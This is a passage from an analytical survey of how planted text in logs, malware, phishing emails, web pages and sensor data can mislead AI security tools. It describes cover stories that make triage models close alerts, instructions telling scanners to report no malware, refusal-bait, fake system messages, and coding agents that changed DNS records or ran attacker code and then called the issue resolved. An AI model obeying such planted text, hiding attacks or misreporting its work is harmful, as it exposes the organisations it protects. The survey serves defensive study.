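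The severity rating served as a control. Its field name is a single word, so both programs could read it, and both scored the model at 58%. The model's answers were the same in both scorings, so the 0% came entirely from the scoring program. The 76% is less certain because the tolerant program also merged detailed labels into broad categories, the researchers did not measure how often it credited a wrong answer, and they had only 50 test entries.

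Only one of the 50 entries was harmless, so the test mainly measures whether the model names the right kind of attack, not whether it reports one. In a test of triage, unreadable answers could distort the baseline miss rate in either direction. The rate would be too high if the scoring program counted them as "nothing reported" and too low if it counted them as alarms.

Output limits can cause the same problem. Before training, Canale's Qwen3-4B tended to list every piece of evidence, and on 62% of alerts it reached the 320-token limit before giving a verdict. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, 0.3% of its answers were invalid.

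Injected text might also make unreadable answers more common. For example, a forged ending could lead a model to skip the field that the program expects. Counting every such answer as a hidden attack would overstate the effect of the injection, although a SOC would lose the alert if its own software dropped the answer. Garware and Zisad recommend that, wherever accuracy is below 50%, researchers report the numbers of wrong, empty and unreadable answers separately. A study of injected text could usefully do the same for both the clean and the attacked runs.

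### Calculating the added misses

Canale's test of an adaptive attacker gives enough detail for a full calculation. The fixed instructions hid too little to calculate from. When they appeared in half the fields an attacker could write, flash-lite encountered them in 13 attacks and Gemini 4 in seven, and neither model closed an attack because of them. The adaptive attacker instead wrote cover stories, plausible innocent explanations for the activity.

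The attacker tried injected text only on attacks that the model had kept open without it. The table gives the published percentages as numbers of attacks.

| | Flash-lite, first attempt | Flash-lite, up to eight attempts | Gemini 4, first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks tested | 46 | 46 | 28 |
| Closed without injected text (baseline misses) | 19 | 19 | 4 |
| Closed only with a cover story (added misses) | 6 | 15 | 4 |
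| All closures | 25 (54%) | 34 (74%) | 8 (29%) |
| Added misses as a share of all attacks | 13% | 33% | 14% |
| Added misses as a share of attacks the model had kept open | 22% | 56% | 17% |

A study with no clean run, like Pandey and Bhujang's, would report only the total share of attacks missed. For flash-lite, it would find that 54% of attacks with a cover story went unreported after one attempt, but not that 19 of those 25 attacks would have gone unreported without the cover story.

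Leaving out the baseline would also distort the comparison between the models. Flash-lite looks almost twice as vulnerable as Gemini 4 by total closures, but the cover stories added misses at about the same rate, 13% of all attacks for flash-lite and 14% for Gemini 4. Gemini 4 does better mostly because it misses fewer attacks in ordinary triage. The added misses, six for flash-lite and four for Gemini 4, are too few to show whether one model resists cover stories better than the other.

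In the last two rows, the share of all attacks measures how many more attacks a SOC would lose, and the share of attacks that the model had kept open measures how persuasive the injected text is. The second share leaves out attacks that the model already missed, because the injected text can't show any effect on them.

The totals are right only if the 19 baseline misses would stay closed with a cover story added to their entries. Canale didn't test this, and some might have reopened, as three did under the fixed instructions.

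Some attacks may also have closed by chance. If verdicts flipped at random about 10% of the time, as often as they flipped in the paired test of fixed instructions, two or three of flash-lite's 27 open attacks might have closed on the first attempt regardless of the text, compared with the six that did. If each new attempt gave every open attack a fresh 10% chance of closing, 57% (1 − 0.9⁸) would close within eight attempts, almost the same as the attacker's 56%.

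That calculation probably overstates the effect of chance. The 10% includes verdicts that changed against the attacker, and an attack that looks obvious on the first attempt would probably look obvious on all eight. Gemini 4 also closed no further attacks on its second, third and fourth attempts, when chance alone should have produced a few. The test lacked a run with meaningless text, which would be needed to measure how many closures were due to chance.

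An attack can also remain visible after one of its alerts is closed. With the confidence rule in place, the share of open attacks that the cover stories closed fell from 56% to 30% for flash-lite after eight attempts, and from 17% to 8% for Gemini 4 after four. Canale then tried the attacker on the redesigned pipeline. Only eight of the 25 attacks that depended on Gemini 4's verdict contained a field the attacker could write. One of those closed on a rerun without any injected text, so it was a baseline miss. The attacker had four attempts at each of the other seven and hid none of them. In two cases it got Gemini 4 to close an alert, but each of those attacks had raised another alert that the attacker could not write to.

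## Demonstrations on products in use

Canale's pipeline was a simulation, but researchers have also planted text in logs that real products read, and published the results. These reports show that manipulation can happen but not how often, since researchers tend to publish the attempts that worked and seldom count those that failed. None of the reports describes a clean run. In most of the tests, the planted entry recorded no other attack, so there was little to hide.

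| What read the logs | Disclosed | Result | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini Cloud Assist | March 2025 | Phishing link in a summary (misdirected action) | Google stopped making links clickable in log summaries |
| Three unnamed models | September 2025 | False source addresses (alteration) | Microsoft gave no priority to the long Windows fields that one test used |
| OpenClaw, a personal assistant | February 2026 | The agent reported the injection | The maintainers patched the logging |
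| Coding agents connected to Cloudflare, Datadog and Sentry | August 2026 | Agents changed settings and ran code (misdirected action) | Sentry added a filter, but the underlying weakness remains |

None of the four demonstrations was designed to show an attack being concealed. The Cloudflare attack comes closest, because the agent handed a company's domain to the attacker and then reported the problem as resolved.

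### A phishing link in a log summary

Gemini Cloud Assist is the AI assistant in Google's cloud platform, and customers can ask it to explain their logs. *The Trifecta*, by the security company Tenable, describes how its researchers sent a request with injected text in the browser name to a small program on that platform. The text imitated the end of the field that contained it. The researchers then acted as the customer and asked Gemini for a summary, which included the attacker's message and a link to a phishing page.

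Clicking a button that explains a single log entry triggered the attack, but a customer could also trigger it without selecting the planted entry, by asking a general question such as what had run most recently. The attacker needed no account, and Tenable points out that someone could send the same text to every public service on Google's cloud and wait for a customer to ask about their logs.

Gemini's interface also made the planted text hard to find, because it shortened the material the model had received and the customer had to click "Additional prompt details" to see the full entry. This was not concealment, because the interface hid only the injected text. The rest of the request was harmless, so Tenable's test can't show whether Gemini would also have left out an SQL injection in the same entry.

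Tenable's advisory, *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability*, rates the risk as medium. Tenable reported the flaw on 19 December 2024. Google confirmed it two weeks later, paid a bounty in February and announced a fix on 5 March 2025.

Since the fix, Gemini has shown web addresses in log summaries as plain text, so customers can see where a link leads and are unlikely to follow it by accident. Google had already restricted links in Gemini's other answers, and the fix mostly extended that restriction to log summaries.

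The published description of the fix covers only what the customer sees. Google may also have changed how the model reads logs, but Tenable's two accounts don't mention this or a retest. If the model still accepts planted text, an attacker's message could appear in a summary without a working link, and the customer could still act on it. Tenable also suggested, but did not demonstrate, that planted text might make Gemini look up a customer's publicly reachable systems and put the results in a link. For that to work now, the customer would have to copy out the address.

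Blocking links doesn't stop every leak either. In a separate test of Gemini's web-browsing tool, Tenable got the model to send a user's saved information to an outside server by fetching a web page, without the user clicking anything. Google has since blocked that route.

The fix does almost nothing to prevent concealment, because the false summary of the shop's traffic contains no link and Gemini would still display it unchanged.

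### Changed addresses

Tom Neaves of the SpiderLabs research team (formerly at Trustwave and now at LevelBlue) tested three unnamed models rather than a named security product. He gave each model a two-sentence system prompt and a single log entry, and says he did the work in one afternoon. In his post, he shows one output for each set-up and doesn't say how many attempts he made first.

The injected text was a plain order to change the source address and not mention the change. Moving the order from the browser name to the requested URL gave the same result. Plain orders rarely hid an attack in Pandey and Bhujang's tests, but this one worked in Neaves's. The difference fits the finding by Gong and colleagues that models more readily make a plausible error in a normal-looking answer. But four printed outputs from unknown models can't establish that explanation, and the models might have been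 weaker.

In the Windows test, the summary reported the failed login recorded in the log, but it named a payroll computer as the source and advised the analyst to check the false address for malicious activity. Neaves suggested that an attacker could use this to keep analysts busy investigating the payroll computer while the real attack continued elsewhere, but did not test this.

The same summary also removed the signs of manipulation. The planted text filled most of the user-name field and all of the domain field, but the summary listed the account as "Administrator" and the domain as unspecified. An analyst reading the original event would have noticed the strange account name at once.

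Neaves held back the Windows details at first while he contacted the vendor. LevelBlue's *Scenario 3*, published in 2026, identifies the vendor as Microsoft. Neaves had asked Microsoft whether it had overlooked the long user names and domains that Windows would record. Microsoft decided the issue did not meet its threshold for immediate servicing, and LevelBlue reports no later change.

Microsoft's decision concerned the length of Windows fields, not any AI product, since Neaves didn't say whose models he used. A strict limit of 20 characters would have blocked the text in his Windows test but not in the other two, which used web and remote-login logs. It would also have truncated evidence that an investigator might want.

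### An agent that reported the injection

OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that can read a user's email, use cloud services and run commands on the user's computer. It also reads its own logs when a user asks for help with a fault. According to Eye Security's *Log Poisoning in OpenClaw* (2026), the software logged two attacker-controlled fields without sanitizing them whenever a connection closed early. The fields could hold nearly 15,000 characters, and the sender didn't have to log in.

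The security company used that space for a long set of planted instructions, formatted to look like a separate log record. The agent read them, warned the user about a possible prompt injection and took no harmful action. The company's shorter account, *Log poisoning in AI agents* (Kerkhofs, 2026), attributes this to OpenClaw's "guardrails". Neither account names the model, so readers can't tell whether the model recognised the attack or other software did.

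Eye Security writes that it could not "reliably" make the agent obey, so it may sometimes have partly succeeded. It argues that a determined attacker might write something more convincing, which is plausible because the test used obvious instructions, and Canale's cover stories worked where fixed orders did not. But the published test shows only that an outsider's text could reach the model.

OpenClaw's maintainers fixed the logging in version 2026.2.13, before Eye Security published its findings on 17 February 2026. GitLab's *GHSA-g27f-9qjv-22pm* (2026), an entry in a database of software flaws, gives the issue a severity of 3.1 out of 10. The score is based on the assumptions that the attack is difficult, needs some action by the user and exposes no data. In an advisory quoted in eSecurity Planet's *OpenClaw Flaw Enables AI Log Poisoning Risk*, the maintainers say the impact is limited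 for anyone who does not feed logs to a language model. This does not cover users who ask OpenClaw to debug itself, because doing so feeds its logs to the model.

Cleaning and shortening the fields leaves no room for long instructions and makes a forged record harder to write, but a one-sentence claim that a request was an approved test would still fit in a field of ordinary length.

In 2026, Noma Security disclosed GrafanaGhost, an attack on the AI assistant of Grafana, a company whose dashboards display monitoring data. CyberScoop's *‘GrafanaGhost’ bypasses Grafana’s AI defenses without leaving a trace* reports that the attack could steal data without any user interaction. Grafana's security chief, Joe McManus, disputes this. In a statement reported by SecurityWeek, he said that users would have had to tell the assistant repeatedly to follow the instructions in the logs, even after it had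 warned them that the instructions were malicious. Grafana fixed a related flaw in how it displayed images. Neither account involves hiding an attack.

### Agents that acted on what they read

On 9 August 2026, at the DEF CON hacking conference in Las Vegas, the Israeli start-up Tenet Security presented a group of attacks it calls Ghostjacking, which target agents that read data from three services. Cloudflare routes and filters web traffic, Datadog collects logs and performance data, and Sentry collects error reports from software. Developers connect these services to coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor, which can then investigate faults and often have permission to fix them.

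SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* describes the Cloudflare attack. The attacker sends a request that the firewall is certain to block, with a browser name containing text written to look like security scanner output. Cloudflare blocks the request and logs the browser name. Later, a user asks an agent to review the blocked requests and fix any errors. In Tenet's demonstration, a Cursor agent responded to the false finding by changing the company's DNS records, which would let the attacker receive the company's web traffic and email.

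Tenet says the attack worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6. The press accounts don't give the number of runs. If there were only ten, nine successes would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 56% to almost 100%.

The figure contrasts with LogJack, in which Sonnet 4.6 never issued a planted command word for word. The tests used different tools and tasks, and Shah's texts were fixed, whereas Tenet could refine its own. According to SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*, Tenet had one AI session write an attack against another, and each refusal revealed wording that the target would accept. An outsider attacking a real company would not see those refusals, but one who can buy the same product can rehearse on a private copy. Repeated attempts are therefore more realistic here than in Canale's test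 of a SOC's private pipeline.

In the other two attacks, the attacker writes the whole log entry. Companies put Datadog and Sentry keys in the code of their web pages so that visitors' browsers can send error data. Anyone who copies a key can send false data. Tenet found more than 2,700 such keys for Datadog and nearly 2,400 for Sentry. In the Datadog attack, a planted alert led Claude Code to run the attacker's command and give away cloud credentials.

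Sentry's agent, Seer, read a planted false error report and presented the attacker's fix as its own finding. Cursor accepted the finding and ran the attacker's code. A SOC could have the same problem if one model summarised logs for another. The second model would receive the attacker's claim as the first model's analysis, with nothing to show that it came from a field the attacker wrote.

The number of exposed companies is uncertain. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* reports that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable, apparently because 42% of them use Cloudflare and 48% use Datadog. But a company is exposed to these attacks only if it also connects an agent that can do damage. SC Media counts at least 48 organisations with a potentially susceptible Cloudflare set-up, six of them confirmed Fortune 500 companies.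 Callahan (2026), in *Agentjacking at DEF CON 34*, estimates that about 27% of the Fortune 1000, or some 270 companies, are exposed through Cloudflare, but does not explain the estimate.

The August demonstrations were laboratory tests, but Tenet's earlier work on Sentry seems to have reached real companies. SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* reports that Tenet got its test code to run through the AI assistants of over 100 companies, including a Fortune 100 technology firm. Callahan gives a success rate of 85% and calls the work controlled testing across more than 100 organisations. Under either description, this is the best evidence in these disclosures that planted log text can control agents as companies set them up.

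Tenet told Sentry about that earlier attack on 3 June 2026, and Sentry added a content filter. According to Callahan, the filter looks for one string, and Sentry declined to fix the root cause, calling that "technically not defensible". Tenet also reported its findings to Cloudflare and Datadog in June. It says the companies fixed what they could before the talk and the platforms acknowledge they cannot fix the rest. None of the press accounts quotes Cloudflare or Datadog, so Tenet is the only source for their position. The damage also depends on what permissions a customer gives its agent.

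All three attacks produced misdirected actions, and the nine-in-ten figure appears to count domain takeovers. The Cloudflare attack may also have been concealed from the user, because SecurityWeek and Infosecurity Magazine both report that the agent described the issue as resolved. A user who had asked about blocked requests would be reassured while the company's traffic went to the attacker.

Neither account includes the agent's report. A careful reader could have found the takeover if the report listed the DNS changes, but the attack was well hidden if the report only described the finding as resolved. Tenet may not have needed a separate instruction to make the agent reassure the user. Once the agent accepted the false finding, changing the records counted as the repair, so even a truthful report of its work would mislead the user.

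### Assistants built for SOCs

Unlike Cloud Assist, OpenClaw and the coding agents, Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent exists mainly to triage security alerts. Microsoft says the agent starts whenever Defender, Microsoft's security software, raises an alert of a supported type. If the agent decides that the alert is a false positive, it labels it as one and resolves it. Otherwise, the incident stays open for an analyst. Microsoft offers the agent for emails that users report as suspicious and, in preview, for some cloud and identity alerts, including possible path traversal against web services.

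In this product, an attack would be hidden if the agent wrongly classified its alert as a false positive. The alert would then close without an analyst's decision. The evidence would still be available, because analysts can filter for incidents the agent has handled and read the reasons it attached. But a SOC uses such an agent to avoid reading every alert, and the cover story that caused the error would probably appear in the agent's explanation too.

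No researcher seems to have published a successful log injection against this agent or any other named SOC assistant. That is only weak evidence that the assistants resist it, because testing one requires a licence and a realistic network, and the system for reporting software flaws is better suited to other kinds of flaw. In April, for example, Splunk (2026) published an advisory about an add-on that connects AI models to its SIEM and let certain privileged users read other people's login tokens. Splunk scored the flaw 7.2 out of 10.

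Such scores depend on how far a flaw exposes data, changes it or interrupts a service. A summary that wrongly describes an attack as routine might do none of these directly, even if the undetected attack later did all of them. Google's bug-bounty programme had also excluded bypasses of its AI filters. Researchers who want a vendor to respond therefore have more reason to demonstrate a phishing link or stolen credentials than an omission from a summary, which may partly explain why the public cases contain so little concealment.

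The one reported case in which a SOC assistant called an attack harmless comes from ManageEngine, a company that sells security software. Its *AI prompt injection attacks* describes a simulated attack on a financial services firm. The testers put injected text in the DNS records of domains that the malware contacted for instructions. The text described this traffic as ordinary content delivery, which websites use to send files quickly to visitors. When the SOC's assistant analysed the DNS logs, its summary at first described the traffic as benign. A human analyst caught the mistake because other data showed that the domain was newly registered.

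This would be concealment by an innocent explanation, the method that worked best in Canale's tests. But ManageEngine does not name the firm or the assistant, so nobody can repeat the test. It also says that the injected text steered the assistant away from the registration date, but it does not describe a run on the same traffic with ordinary DNS records. Malware often imitates content-delivery traffic, so the assistant might have called it benign even without the injected text.

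## Attempts found in real malware, email and web pages

Since at least January 2025, criminals and state-linked groups have also put text aimed at AI security tools in malware, software packages, phishing emails and scam web pages. Most of this text is instructions to treat something malicious as safe, so it is attempted concealment, although the model is reading a file or message instead of a log. Security companies have published many such attempts and a few tests of them, but none of their reports confirms that the text got an attack past a real organisation's defences.

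| Where the text was | When it came to light | Intended effect | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skynet, an unfinished malware sample | June 2025 | Clean verdict | Failed in the finder's tests |
| Phishing email posing as a Booking.com invoice | September 2025 | Benign verdict | None reported |
| Scam advertisement | December 2025 | Approval by an AI reviewer | No confirmed success |
| Scripts hosted by Cloudflare | March 2026 | Clean verdict | Helped or backfired in later tests, depending on the model and the amount of text |
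| Phishing emails padded with harmless text | May 2026 | Benign verdict | The finder never saw it work |
| Shai-Hulud software packages | June 2026 | Clean verdict, or no verdict | Some test set-ups refused to analyse one sample, others caught it |
| macOS.Gaslight, Mac malware | June 2026 | Abandoned analysis | No test reported |

### Malware that addresses the AI reading it

In early June 2025, somebody in the Netherlands uploaded a Windows program called Skynet to VirusTotal, a website that checks files with many antivirus products. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a line of text in the code containing an instruction for any AI reading it to forget its other instructions and report that it had found no malware. The researchers gave the code to OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, and neither followed the instruction. Check Point's *AI Evasion* adds that the company's own analysis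 system flagged the file as malicious and detected the attempted prompt injection.

Skynet may never have threatened anyone. It looked unfinished, and it printed the data it collected on the screen instead of sending it to an attacker. Its injected text was also a direct instruction, a method that never produced a benign label in Pandey and Bhujang's tests.

FRUITSHELL, a short script from January 2025 that lets an attacker control a computer remotely, predates Skynet, which Check Point called the first documented case. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026), from Cisco's threat research team Talos, identifies FRUITSHELL as the first case. A comment at the top, addressed to AI tools, describes the script as harmless arithmetic and has no effect when the script runs. Google's threat researchers have reported FRUITSHELL in active use.

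Over the next 15 months, Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine other scripts by at least four attackers. Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026) reports that Talos traced one text of this kind to an instructor who trains red teams, the specialists organisations hire to attack their own systems. Attackers were therefore copying the trick from each other or from a common source. The copying doesn't show that the trick works, because a comment is easy to add and can't break the malware.

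By July 2026, Talos had collected 84 samples containing such text, from four malware families. In its tests, the best techniques steered the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs, a much higher success rate than Skynet's. As with log summaries, the text may not account for all of that 35%, because the models might have missed some of the same samples without it.

Fetterman argues that text of this kind is always detectable because it has to be plain text. That is true of a comment that mentions AI, but a comment could also describe malicious code as a routine test without mentioning AI. Anyone could read that comment, but a search for text aimed at models would have nothing to identify it by.

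Injected text can also give malware away. Koi Security found a package on npm, a public registry of JavaScript code, that posed as an add-on for a popular code-checking tool. Koi's scanner flagged the package because of an unused line telling AI tools that the code was legitimate and tested. According to The Hacker News (2025), the package had been on npm since February 2024, had 18,988 downloads and was still available in December 2025. These figures don't show that the injected text worked, because there is no evidence that an AI scanner ever examined the package and passed it.

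### Text meant to stop the analysis

Some attackers try to interrupt an AI tool's analysis instead of getting a clean verdict from it. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes Mac malware that steals passwords and browser data, and links it with high confidence to North Korea. The malware contains 38 fake system messages about expired sessions, full disks and repeated failures, with markers that imitate those an AI analysis tool might put around its data. The messages are meant to make a model respond as if its own session had failed and abandon or shorten the analysis. SentinelLABS does not report testing whether this works.

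Shai-Hulud, a family of malware that spreads through software packages, has used another way to stop an AI scanner from answering. *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, 2026) analyses a sample that opened with text resembling a request that models must refuse. Many AI services run a separate safety filter on the model's input and output. If the filter blocks the response, the scanner gets a refusal, which badly designed software may record as "nothing found".

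Cohen, a researcher at the security company JFrog, gave the same file to several models through chat pages, APIs, a coding agent and a local installation. Some set-ups refused to analyse it, while others read the whole file and reported both the malware and the injected text. One model did both, depending on how Cohen accessed it. In the blocked cases, Cohen saw the model mention the suspicious code before a filter replaced the response with a refusal, so the model had detected the malware but the user did not receive the finding.

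Zscaler's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution* (2026) covers a wave of malicious packages from 8 June 2026 in Python's public registry, involving 37 files across 19 packages. The injected text asked for a clean verdict. Zscaler treats a false verdict and a refusal as two routes to the same outcome, because a scanner that counts a missing answer as a pass lets the package through either way. It gives no example of either route defeating a scanner in use. Copycats could have been behind this wave, since the worm's source code became public in May.

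*GuardBreaker* (2026), from the security company ESET, describes an attack on a particular target in Ukraine, unlike these packages, which went out to whoever might install them. The Russia-aligned group UAC-0099 put a decoy request on a forbidden subject in a script that installs more of its malware. ESET takes this as a sign that the group expected the target's defences to include an AI system. The group's other recent attacks checked for analysis software such as Wireshark, so it does adapt to the tools it expects.

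A refusal would affect a log summariser differently from a file scanner. If one entry made the model refuse a whole batch, the SOC would lose the summary of every entry, including those showing unrelated attacks. But analysts are more likely to notice a missing summary than a false one, unless their software displays an empty result as no suspicious activity.

### Cloudflare's test of the notices it found

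Cloudflare lets customers run scripts on its network and uses language models to check them for abuse. In March 2026 its researchers saw a surge in scripts that relayed VPN and proxy traffic. One script contained thousands of lines of repeated notices, in several languages, assuring AI reviewers that the code was safe.

Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) then tests whether such notices work. The researchers added different numbers of notices to 100 scripts they knew to be malicious or abusive and asked seven unnamed models for a verdict, making 18,400 requests in all. Unlike most reports of real attempts, the study includes the models' verdicts on the same scripts without notices.

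| Share of the file taken up by notices | Average share of scripts detected |
|---|---|
| None | 67.3% |
| Less than 1% | 53.3% |
| More than 25% | 99% |

Cloudflare concludes that a few notices help the attacker but a great many expose the script. The averages exaggerate this pattern, because file size affects both the notices' share of a file and the detection rate. A few notices make up less than 1% of a file only if the file is long, and the models detected only 12–18% of scripts over 3 megabytes, compared with nearly every script under 500 kilobytes. Notices can fill a quarter of a short file more easily than a quarter of a long one, so the 99% detection rate may partly reflect short files that the models would have caught without any notices.

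Results for single models are better evidence. Adding 20 notices to the scripts reduced detection by one of the cheaper models from 90% to 67%. One of the more capable models hardly reacted to small numbers of notices, but at 1,000 its detection rate rose from 67% to 76%. The script that prompted the study would probably have worked better with fewer notices, since most of the models treated a huge number of safety claims as a sign of fraud.

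At 1,000 notices or more, some of the capable models also returned garbled text or refusals instead of a verdict. A program that blocks a script only after a clear "malicious" verdict would let these scripts run. Cloudflare excluded malformed responses from its comparison by share of notices, so those detection rates don't count any scripts that might have got through this way.

The length of the scripts hid more malicious code than the notices did. Some of the malicious scripts already contained large, legitimate code libraries, which the researchers had not added. The researchers also had to cut text from 47 scripts to fit the models' context windows, so in some cases the model might not have read the malicious part.

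### Phishing emails

On 6 September 2025, attackers sent an email that posed as an invoice from Booking.com. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* reports an analysis of it by the email security company StrongestLayer. Text hidden from the recipient told language models to classify the message as benign and supplied a ready-made assessment that described it as a routine, low-risk invoice notice. The attachment exploited an old Windows flaw to download another file, which contained more injected text. SC Media doesn't report whether any scanner accepted the false assessment.

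Bertiger and Wescott of Sublime Security, another email security company, wrote in May 2026 that orders like these make up less than 1% of the prompt injections the company finds. Attackers more often hide a large amount of harmless text in a phishing email, a version of burying the evidence. Sublime caught a fake cloud-storage notice that contained the small print of a real Adidas newsletter in zero-size text, and a fake health-insurance message that contained a scene from a romance novel in almost the same colour as the background.

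Bertiger and Wescott suggest that attackers have moved away from orders because developers now expect them. Alternatively, the padding may not be aimed at language models in particular. A page of newsletter text could also mislead a filter that judges emails by their overall wording, and Sublime's AI analyst described the novel extract as an attempt to evade spam filters.

Wescott told IT Brew that he had seen "a few dozen" different cases in one week. He also said that Sublime had not seen the tactic work, though he could imagine a situation in which it would. Attackers have a growing incentive to keep trying because more organisations are using AI for threat detection and monitoring. IT Brew cites a survey by the email security company Mimecast in which 55% did so, up from 46% a year earlier.

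*Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (Scholten and Filar, 2026), which Sublime published in June, describes a rarer case, an email that tried to steal passwords with a fake shared document. Below a long blank space, the email contained text that looked like information about the user's open browser tabs, followed by sentences written as if by an AI assistant. Scholten and Filar think the attacker wanted a scanner to mistake these sentences for its own reasoning, which would resemble the forged reasoning that Ye and colleagues tested. Sublime's system flagged the email, partly because of the suspicious link and the unknown sender.

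The attacker may have pasted the passage in by accident, though, after using a browser's built-in assistant to write the email. It reads like the background information that such an assistant receives. Scholten and Filar themselves say part of it might be a tracking code or a marker for the phishing page.

### Web pages

Researchers can survey the web more thoroughly than private email because they can download the pages. Khodayari and Acharya (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, analysed 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed 15,300 injections on 11,700 pages, or roughly one page for every 100,000 addresses. Many were not attacks in the usual sense. Some site owners wanted to keep AI systems from copying their content or to detect AI visitors, while others wanted to improve their reputation or cause disruption. The targets included search tools, customer-support agents and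 software that screens job applicants.

Models complied with these injections in at most 8% of cases. The highest rate was for smaller models that received the page as plain text, and compliance fell when the input kept the page's structure. Log entries usually reach a model as named fields, which might also lower compliance. The 8% covers instructions of every kind, so it doesn't measure how often models would hide an attack.

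Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* summarises two surveys that Google and the security company Forcepoint published in the same week of 2026. Google searched an archive of two to three billion pages a month and found that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Forcepoint found injections that tried to make agents send payments. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, although Forcepoint saw the same templates on several sites and suspects that their authors share tools.

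The web case most like hiding an attack is an advertisement for "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. *Fooling AI Agents*, by Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that the page contained 24 separate injection attempts, which the page's author had labelled by technique. In them, the author told an AI advertising reviewer that a compliance team had already checked the content and that it should approve the page. Like the shop's false note about an approved test, the text relies on a claim of authority that the model can't check from the page alone.

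Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such text fooled a working advertising reviewer. An advertiser whose text did so would find out quickly, because the advertisement would run, but someone who plants text in a company's logs rarely gets such feedback.

### Server logs

Real server logs contain text connected with language models, but the published examples have purposes other than manipulating log summaries. In *How many states are there in the United States?*, Stevens (2026) examined logs from honeypots, decoy machines that record what attackers do, and found many requests that put this question to language models. The senders were looking for models left open to the internet that they could use for free. Sysdig, a cloud security company, found attack requests with labels in the browser name. It thinks the labels were meant to get the attacker's own model to cooperate, and they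 did not affect how Sysdig classified the traffic.

None of these reports describes a real attacker's text aimed at a log summariser, or an intrusion that a log summary hid. LevelBlue altered source addresses in its own proof-of-concept tests. Honeypot operators are well placed to notice a broad campaign, because some of the text that attackers sent to servers at random should reach honeypots, but they would probably miss an attacker who targeted one company.

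Logs are also much harder for outside researchers to search than malware or web pages. Talos can search files that people have uploaded, and anyone can download an npm package, but only a company and its suppliers can read the company's logs. The lack of published cases involving logs is therefore weaker evidence that attempts are rare than a similar lack would be for web pages.

### Why caught attempts are a biased sample

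Security companies mostly find injected text by catching the attack that carries it. If 100 phishing emails contain hidden text and 30 get past a scanner because of it, the company finds the other 70 in quarantine and can truthfully report that it caught every example it has. Sublime's examples come from a process like this, so they show that its system can catch such emails but not how often it does. Sublime also sells that system, so it has a commercial reason to publish its successes.

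Search methods also limit which attempts are found. Forcepoint searched for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" and "if you are an LLM", which would find direct orders but miss most cover stories, including ones like those that worked in Canale's tests. Published examples therefore probably overrepresent the crudest attempts.

Other reporting practices also make the threat look larger. Unit 42 rates the severity of each web injection by its author's intent, because defenders have little information about which techniques succeed. An instruction to delete a database therefore counts as critical even if no agent with database access ever reads the page. Malware collections may also include samples that never reached a victim. According to SecurityWeek's *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate*, Unit 42 checked 405 malware samples with some connection to AI and found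 only 12 on customers' working machines. Most of those samples had nothing to do with misleading scanners, and Unit 42 matched only exact copies of files, so it could have missed altered versions. Still, the low count is a reason not to assume that every sample like Skynet was used in an attack.

Talos, JFrog and Cloudflare ran models on real or realistic injected text, so they could observe successful attacks that no victim would have reported. Unlike the vendors' lists of caught emails, their results include some clear failures of AI tools. But they tested text that someone had already found or imitated, and their models may differ from those in a particular company's scanner.

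A successful concealment would be hard to recognise even afterwards. In the shop's case, the staff might learn of the stolen data weeks later, when a criminal offered it for sale. They would have to find the request in the old logs, notice the note in the browser name and still have that night's summary. They would also need summaries of the same logs without the note for comparison. An investigator without the old summary would probably conclude that the SOC had overlooked an alert.

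## Sensor readings turned into text

An outsider could plant a note in the shop's web log because the browser-name field accepts any text, whereas a thermometer reports only a number. Sensors in factories, power grids, buildings and robots produce huge quantities of such numbers, and developers now ask language models to interpret them.

Suppose the shop also has a cold store, and a model writes a nightly report on it. An attacker who wants the stock to spoil unnoticed could use ordinary indirect prompt injection, putting words into a text field stored with the readings, such as the thermometer's name. The attacker could instead make the thermometer report a false temperature. The model would then receive a false description of the cold store, with no instructions, suspicious wording or other reason to doubt it.

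### From a measurement to a description

Software has to turn measurements into text before a language model can read them. The simplest method is to write the numbers into a prompt. *A Survey of Foundation Models for IoT* (2025), which covers networked devices (the "internet of things"), describes prompts that ask a model not trained for the task to name a person's activity from motion-sensor data.

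Raw readings are often too numerous or too varied for this, so software may first *normalise* them (put them on a common scale). In *Think Fast*, Jamshidi, Nikanjam and colleagues (2025) divide each measurement by a fixed reference value, so processor use at 80% of capacity becomes 0.80 on any machine.

Software may also *bin* readings, replacing each exact value with a range. In *Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems*, Kong, Youssef and colleagues (2026) bin values from messages in Modbus, a protocol that industrial controllers use. For example, a message length of 14 bytes becomes the code B2. Finally, the software writes the result as codes or as a sentence. In the cold store, a reading of −17.8 °C might become "temperature normal".

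Each step in turning sensor readings into text discards detail that might expose a forgery. If an attacker replayed one reading all night, the raw numbers would look suspiciously constant, but hourly entries of "normal" would look the same as on any other night.

Kong and colleagues reduce each message to six codes for its direction, function, device, length, time since the previous message and any error. The codes omit the value the message carries, so if an attacker changed only that value, the model would receive an identical description. GPT-4o labelled the messages as normal or critical with about 98% accuracy on two public datasets. It missed 3.75% of the critical messages in one dataset and none in the other. Nobody tried to mislead the model, so these are baseline miss rates.

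### Words stored with the numbers

Readings usually come with a device name, a location, a source or an engineer's comment. In *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026) tested text injected into a field that names a reading's source. Their system tracks electricity demand in Germany and adjusts generation, and a language model explains each adjustment to the operator in one sentence.

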